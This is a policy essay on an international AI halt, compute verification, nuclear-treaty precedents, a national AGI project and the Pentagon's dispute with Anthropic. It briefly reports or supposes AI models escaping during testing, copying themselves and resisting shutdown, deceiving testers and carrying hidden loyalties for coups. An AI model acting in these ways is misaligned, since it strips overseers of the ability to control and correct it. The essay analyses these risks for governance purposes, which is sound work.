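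The main argument against a long halt is that treaties end. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades and the 2015 deal with Iran barely two years in practice. If a halt collapsed, the race would resume, perhaps in a worse political climate, so the AI Futures Project wants to make progress on safety while a deal lasts. It says people should prefer a full halt if they expect the deal to last and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety.

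Plan A could also collapse, and by then both countries would have many more chips and better models. To prepare for this, Plan A proposes building China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the other country could reach them. If the deal failed, each government would supposedly destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them. This seems the weakest part of the plan, because it relies on leaders destroying some of their most valuable assets in the middle of a crisis, and on two other countries agreeing to host data centres that could become targets.

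Smaller steps would not slow anyone down, so they would be easier to agree on. Barnett suggests the two governments tell each other where their major data centres are and share updates on what their unreleased models can do. At home, each could require developers to report incidents, dangerous abilities and stocks of chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes starting with similar reports and audits and building up over years to an international inspection agency. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could then import advanced chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that builds and deploys verification equipment.

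These steps would be useful even if no treaty followed. A list of data centres exchanged now would give later inspectors something to check, and a false entry would be an early sign of bad faith. MIRI's researchers object to relying on these steps. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of their proposal, advises against settling for measures that only keep a halt possible, because the researchers think the situation is already out of hand. Their November draft, however, includes a staged version that begins with transparency.

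### Finding the data centres

Governments can already find the largest sites. Scher and colleagues say that a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find, although their own limit is 16 H100s.

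Governments would have to rely on sales records, reporting laws, police searches and whistleblowers to find small clusters. These tools work when a government wants to find chips that a company is hiding, but much less well when the government itself is hiding them.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 15,000 missing for every million. If each missing chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 15,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about two days and one of 10²⁶ in a little over six months. Even the smaller run would break MIRI's limit, but the AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A cheater would also struggle to keep 15,000 chips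 in one place without anyone noticing. Scattered chips would be harder to detect, which is why methods for training over slow connections are such a threat to an agreement.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the simplest check is to confirm that they are switched off. Inspectors could do this today, but nobody could then use the chips. Connecting the chips with slow cables instead would preserve some of their use. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. A data centre with slow cables could therefore answer customers' questions but not train a large model, at least until developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

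A more precise method would record the work and check samples of it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, has drafted the most detailed design. Suppose American inspectors are checking a Chinese data centre:

1. A device on the network cables copies the traffic to an American computer inside the building.
2. That computer turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the data changes but does not reveal the contents. Only the hashes leave the building, and the Chinese operator can check them first.
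3. The operator keeps the original data. The Americans later choose some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. In a sealed room on the site, separate American and Chinese computers repeat the calculation with the declared model. If the result matches the hash and the work was within the rules, only a signed verdict leaves the room.

*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language explanation of the design, gives the arithmetic. If 1 percent of the work broke the rules, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, but the amount of cheating that could go undetected grows with it. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1 percent of the work is what 1,000 chips can do. If 10,000 checks found no violations, the inspectors could rule out cheating above about 0.03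 percent of the work, or what 30 chips can do.

Sampling also catches only work that passes through the recording devices. Guards would have to watch for extra cables and hidden computers, and Cankaya assumes that they or their sensors would always be present. He has not solved the problem of false alarms either. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. The checks will not deter cheats who can blame every mismatch on a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating.

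The design also suits inference better than training. Each chatbot answer is a separate computation that a computer can repeat. In a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so rerunning one stretch to check it might require the whole data centre. A rule that allows only inference is therefore much easier to check than one that allows some training, which is a practical advantage of starting with a pause, as Plan A does.

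Engineers have started building the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot of the recording and recalculation system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes the results, including failures. The field is still tiny. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that a spring 2026 workshop on the subject drew about 40 people.

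Alexander estimates that the technology will be ready in one to two years, while *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, estimates a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that could report on their own use and resist tampering by a capable state. Even then, each government would have to trust the other's chips. In decades of arms control, the United States and Russia have never agreed on a chip design that both consider safe.

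### Inspecting sites and questioning staff

Long-term inspection is routine in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station. The same methods would work in a data centre, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other's inspectors into one.

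Military and intelligence sites are the hardest case, because a government would be most likely to hide a project there. MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreigners at these sites. Barnett suggests adding satellite images, studies of power supplies and purchase records, but says these only partly replace an inspection.

To enforce the research limits, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so a government could not easily recruit many leading researchers unnoticed. But the draft allows a researcher's own government to supervise the interview, which could discourage honest answers. Interviews would also miss research that AI systems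 do themselves.

| Task | Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find sites with at least 10,000 chips | Satellite images, power use, sales records | Probably works today |
| Find clusters of 16 to 1,000 chips | Reporting laws, searches, whistleblowers | Available, but unreliable if the government is hiding them |
| Confirm that chips are off | Inspectors on site | Works today |
| Prevent large-scale training | Slow connections between chips | Possible today, but better training methods could defeat it |
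| Confirm that chips run only approved models | Recorded traffic and repeated calculations | Prototype |
| Confirm that a training run followed the rules | Repeating parts of the run | Does not exist at frontier scale |
| Monitor chips remotely | Tamper-resistant features in the chip | Does not exist in a form that would stop a capable state |
| Detect banned research by people | Interviews, employment records, auditors | Available, but untested for AI |

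### Which options may close

If governments wait, an agreement may no longer be enforceable. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, and classifies them by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Difficulty of reversing | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less computing; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing such a model; releasing a model that can survive and spread without people |
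| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across scattered sites; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war |
| Reversible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

Nearly everything in the last row is political. A president who changed his mind could admit inspectors or stop listening to companies, but he could not make people forget an algorithm or prove to China that an American company had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, and says even these might fail.

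There may be no clear warning before governments lose an option. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a particular model can start an uncontrollable cycle of AI research. If this summer's models can substantially help to build a catastrophic successor, they are already dangerous, and one of the developments Barnett considers almost irreversible has begun. He therefore wants governments to act before the evidence is clear.

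Acting early has drawbacks too. "We may not know until it is too late" would have been as true in 2023, when models were far weaker, and it will be true next year, so a government cannot use the argument to decide when to stop. Alexander, who supports Plan A, says preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets, and warns that a long delay would leave people exposed to diseases and wars that AI might help prevent. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, hurt markets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

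Barnett's own recommendations are much less burdensome than a halt, but they have drawbacks. He suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing from large cloud companies. That would make chips easier to track, but it would also give more power to the five companies that already own most of them. He also wants new chips to stop working unless their location can be verified, which foreign customers might see as a way for Americans to shut them off. Uncertainty about the danger is a good reason for reporting and for research on verification, because both would be useful at many levels of risk. It is a much weaker reason for stopping all large training runs now, unless one already thinks the danger is high.

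### What nuclear history can teach

Nuclear treaties are the best evidence that rivals can agree to intrusive checks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. Hatz argues the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because past failures show what to avoid.

The Baruch Plan was one of those failures. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb three years later. Hatz reports several explanations for the failure, including Cold War tensions, secrecy, and the Soviet view that the plan would preserve American dominance.

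China could raise the same objection to an agreement that froze everyone in their current positions. MIRI's draft and Plan A partly address it by setting the same limits for both countries, but the United States would still have more chips if the deal collapsed. On the other hand, nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so neither country would have to give one up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has been much more successful and now has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield proposes a similar exchange, with chips as the reward for accepting inspection. He argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each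 type of controlled nuclear equipment. Unlike uranium, however, the same chips can do more every year as algorithms improve.

The treaty has also had failures that an AI agreement might not survive. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, built nuclear weapons, as did North Korea after leaving. The world has lived with four more nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues think a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material. An AI agency that visited only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

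START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is the most encouraging precedent for inspections. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads, required both to share data from missile tests, and led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under an earlier treaty, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory could x-ray containers big enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah. Both countries accepted these inspections although they deeply distrusted each other.

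Those inspectors mostly had to count large objects, and they could do much of the work from outside the factory. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one. START also took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, far longer than the timeline in Amodei's warnings.

Negotiators could save time by starting with what they can already check. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and it still ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. A first AI agreement could pause training only at the largest data centres and leave out small clusters until inspectors can reliably find them.

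## Whether a persuaded government would make AI safer

A government would pause its largest data centres only if its officials feared losing control of AI. But it is much easier to convince an official that AGI could outpace an enemy's scientists in designing weapons than that its owner might be unable to control it. Some people who fear AGI therefore think alerting governments could speed up the race to build it and make a catastrophe more likely.

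### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a race to AGI its top recommendation to Congress for the year. The commission looks for distant problems that Congress is too busy to notice, as two of its members explain in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. It wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. The commission described AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, but its recommendation included no measures for keeping such a system under control.

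Congress does not seem to have set up any such programme. It has asked the Pentagon to study AGI, but not to build it. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up scientific research with AI. His order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's stated aim is scientific discovery rather than AGI.

Some officials still reason much as the commission did. Jay Clayton, the AI czar, argued that the US should be first after a summer of public warnings about loss of control. But his argument may reflect his instructions more than his own view of the warnings, since AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Trump had told him to secure American primacy.

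### The case for a national project

In a national project, the government would direct the leading developers and control the most advanced work. The main attraction is that fewer organisations would be building dangerous models. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all worked for one project, none of them would have to cut short a safety test for fear that another would release first. The government could also guard one set of model weights better than several companies guard theirs, since stopping the most capable foreign spies would probably take help from national security agencies. By pooling the companies' chips, the project might build a longer lead over China than any of them has now, and use part of that lead for safety work.

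*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, is an unusual version of the idea because its main purpose is safety. The government would compel the leading companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety research. Companies could freely build on existing models, but to train slightly more powerful ones, they would have to accept tests and outside audits and keep the weights private. They could carry out the largest training runs only in secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks. Outside scientists would get access to large models to study how they work.

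The project would also build models that no company could yet afford, so officials would learn what such models could do years before they reached the market. Researchers would deliberately train some models to misbehave. If one tried to escape, they might catch it inside a sealed building, and the government would then have solid grounds for stopping further development. FAI accepts that the project might create a superintelligence by accident.

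Parts of this plan are out of date. In 2023, GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million to train, so a government with the Manhattan Project's budget, about $24 billion in today's money, could have got far ahead of the industry. The largest technology companies now each spend more than that on data centres in a year, and the government would probably have to take over those data centres to get ahead of them. The air gap looks like a better idea now than it did in 2023, because it would have made it much harder for OpenAI's test models to escape in July. However, it cannot stop a system from deceiving its testers.

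### The case against it

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI report (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists seven challenges for a national project. It would have to keep its lead, keep its technology away from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any technical limits and keep control of its own AI. It would also have to turn its lead into a decisive advantage over other countries and prevent anyone from using it to seize power at home. If it had a 90 percent chance of meeting each challenge, independent of the others, its chance of meeting all seven would be about 48 percent. The real odds are unknown, the challenges are surely not independent, and failing to gain a decisive advantage over China would not in itself be a catastrophe. But a plan that can fail in this many ways needs better odds on each challenge than anyone can currently promise.

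The most predictable harm is a faster race with China. It is unclear whether China's leaders are trying to be first to superintelligence. If Washington announced a project to dominate AI, they would have a good reason to start trying. If Washington hid the project and they found out, they would probably assume the worst. The US project could then lack a large enough lead to slow down for safety.

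The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The scientists who urged Roosevelt to act feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had concluded that Germany was nowhere near building one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but nearly everyone else kept working. Secrecy kept Vice President Harry Truman from learning the details until he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet spies had been sending reports from inside the project for years.

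A secret AI project could have the same problem. Outside scientists could not point out mistakes in its safety tests, and members of Congress might not know enough to ask the right questions. Giving some outsiders access would help, but officials in a race would be most tempted to deny them the strongest models, where a mistake would matter most.

Barnett and Scher compare the project with three alternatives. They prefer the first, an internationally agreed halt. Governments would first build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. The second, "light touch", is roughly the present situation. In the third, "threat of sabotage", countries slow each other down by threatening to attack AI projects. They use "lock-in" to mean that harmful conditions become permanent, for instance under a global dictatorship.

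| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

According to these ratings, moving from a light touch to a national project would reduce misuse but make war and lock-in more likely, and it would not change the risk of losing control. Anyone who worries mainly about losing control would therefore have little reason to support the move.

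The ratings come from two researchers who expect superintelligence built soon to cause human extinction by default, so they were bound to give a low rating to any plan to build it quickly. They also appear to rate a halt on the assumption that it works, and list the difficulty of achieving one separately. A failed attempt at a halt might leave two suspicious governments with detailed lists of each other's data centres, which would be useful for sabotage. That would probably still be better than a failed national project, which could end in a war or an uncontrollable system.

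### Power in a few hands

A national project could be dangerous even if it never lost control of its AI. Anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work. They worry about AI systems that obey a single leader, hidden loyalties trained into models, and a small group with exclusive access to the strongest models. A national project would make exclusive access much more likely. No competing developer would have comparable AI to detect a plot or help others resist it.

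The risk of government abuse depends on what the government is allowed to do with AI. An agency that can only inspect a model and block its release can still favour its friends and ruin a company, but it cannot use the model to spy on opponents or replace disobedient officials. People who want the government to restrain developers therefore don't have to ask it to own the models.

Power over releases can still give officials influence over a company's other decisions. Under the framework that followed the June 2026 order, officials help decide which organisations get a new model early. A company waiting for their approval has a reason not to offend them over a military contract or a critical report. Outsiders could hardly tell whether this was happening, because the framework is secret. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began before the order, is a much better documented case of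 officials putting pressure on a developer.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

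On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would treat it as a threat to national security and declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

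Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and said no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and covered work on national security systems. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not receive one of the formal determinations until 19 March.

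The Pentagon holds that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote in a memo that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations and had questioned the use of Claude during one. He later said the company had suggested that officers could call it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of Claude. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supports the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) stresses how much uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on.

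Amodei says Anthropic accepted the government's right to make military decisions and never objected to a particular operation. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The company also gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down a model it had delivered. Its bans were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce.

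The Pentagon's principle that elected governments should make military decisions is reasonable, and people who want officials to overrule AI companies on safety rely on much the same idea. But the Pentagon could have acted on it simply by buying from another company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model. Judge Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and that agencies were soon discussing with the company how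 to use Mythos. She found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September. In April, its three judges had declined to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They had weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Her description is accurate, but it would apply equally to a model from OpenAI or Google.

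In September Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law covers any supplier that might manipulate its product, whatever its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would add more restrictions to Claude, because it already trains some in. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the majority excused the lack of a prior hearing because the war with Iran began within days. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk.

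| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence purchasing statute from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by a supplier, with or without malice |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Failed contract negotiations |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
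| Status in early December | Permanently blocked | In force |

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ban does not cover the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not decided by 5 December. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

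Seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, warn in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. They are probably right about limits on military use, but the ruling is less of a threat to work the Pentagon has no reason to oppose, such as testing whether a model would resist being shut down.

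The case also gives some support to people who think it is risky to alarm the government. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November the America First Policy Institute asked the court to leave the ruling alone, and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose. It is natural enough to infer that if AI is as dangerous as its makers believe, a private company should not have the last word on how the armed forces use it. Anthropic meant its warnings to encourage restraint, but its opponents have used them to argue for more military control. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, now helps lead Trump's task force on AI.

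### Why people still want to alert governments

The best reply is that officials will notice AGI whatever anyone does. The China commission called for a race seventeen months before Anthropic announced Mythos. If people who fear loss of control kept quiet, officials would learn about AGI from generals, chip companies and intelligence reports on China. It also matters who reaches officials first, because one who has spent two years running a programme to beat China has a budget and a reputation tied to it, and will be much harder to persuade that winning is dangerous.

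This is a convincing argument against staying silent, but it doesn't justify every kind of warning. Advocates can't control which of their points about AGI officials remember. A briefing that spends an hour on what AGI could do and five minutes on why it might escape control is likely to create another supporter of the race to build it.

Supporters of government action also say that Congress, the courts and published rules can prevent abuse. Anthropic's experience is mixed evidence for this. Judge Lin suspended one designation within a month, after Anthropic told her the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But the other has stayed in force, partly because of a war. Officials who believed they were racing China to superintelligence could claim an emergency for years. Judges also need somebody to bring a case, and a company that had become part of a national project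 would be unlikely to sue the government.

Congress could watch such a project from the start. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a committee drawn from both chambers to deal with the dangers of AI that automates AI research. Committee members and staff with security clearances could question officials about work that outsiders were not allowed to see. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) proposes useful tests for any new measure. It should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, and it should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. The Pentagon's designation does badly on the second test, because Anthropic lost business by keeping its limits.

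People who distrust the government also have to say who should decide instead. If the government stayed out, a few unelected executives would decide when to build superintelligence and who could use it, under pressure from investors and competitors. FAI wanted government computing partly to guard against such corporate power. One company's principles are also a weak check on the state, since the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a competitor almost immediately. But several companies can expose each other's failures, and some of their staff can resign and speak publicly. A national project would remove much of this scrutiny. Inspecting and licensing several developers would preserve it, which is a good reason to prefer regulation to a government takeover.

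### When each side would be right

Alerting officials is most likely to backfire if they fear only what an enemy would do with AGI. One way to check whether this is all they fear is to ask how they would react if an American company, well ahead of China, were about to build a superintelligence it did not know how to control. Officials who understand the danger would want to stop the company, but those who would be relieved that it was American have learned only that AGI is powerful. Giving them more authority would probably speed up AGI development.

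Even officials who understand the danger could abuse their power without oversight. The optimists' prediction is more plausible if Congress receives regular reports, companies can challenge an order before a judge within days, and published rules specify what triggers an order. It also helps if the people who decide whether a model is safe don't buy models for the military. If a small group around the president did both jobs in secret, it could punish a cautious developer and keep the strongest AI for itself, and it would be tempted to do so under any administration.

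Finally, much depends on whether China can see what the United States is doing. If American officials slowed their own companies but kept the work secret, Chinese leaders could not tell a pause from secret acceleration, and would be foolish to slow down in response. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, from September 2026, says that a country considering slowing AI must also make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint. Officials who saw AGI mainly as a weapon would be very unlikely to accept the inspections needed to secure that restraint.
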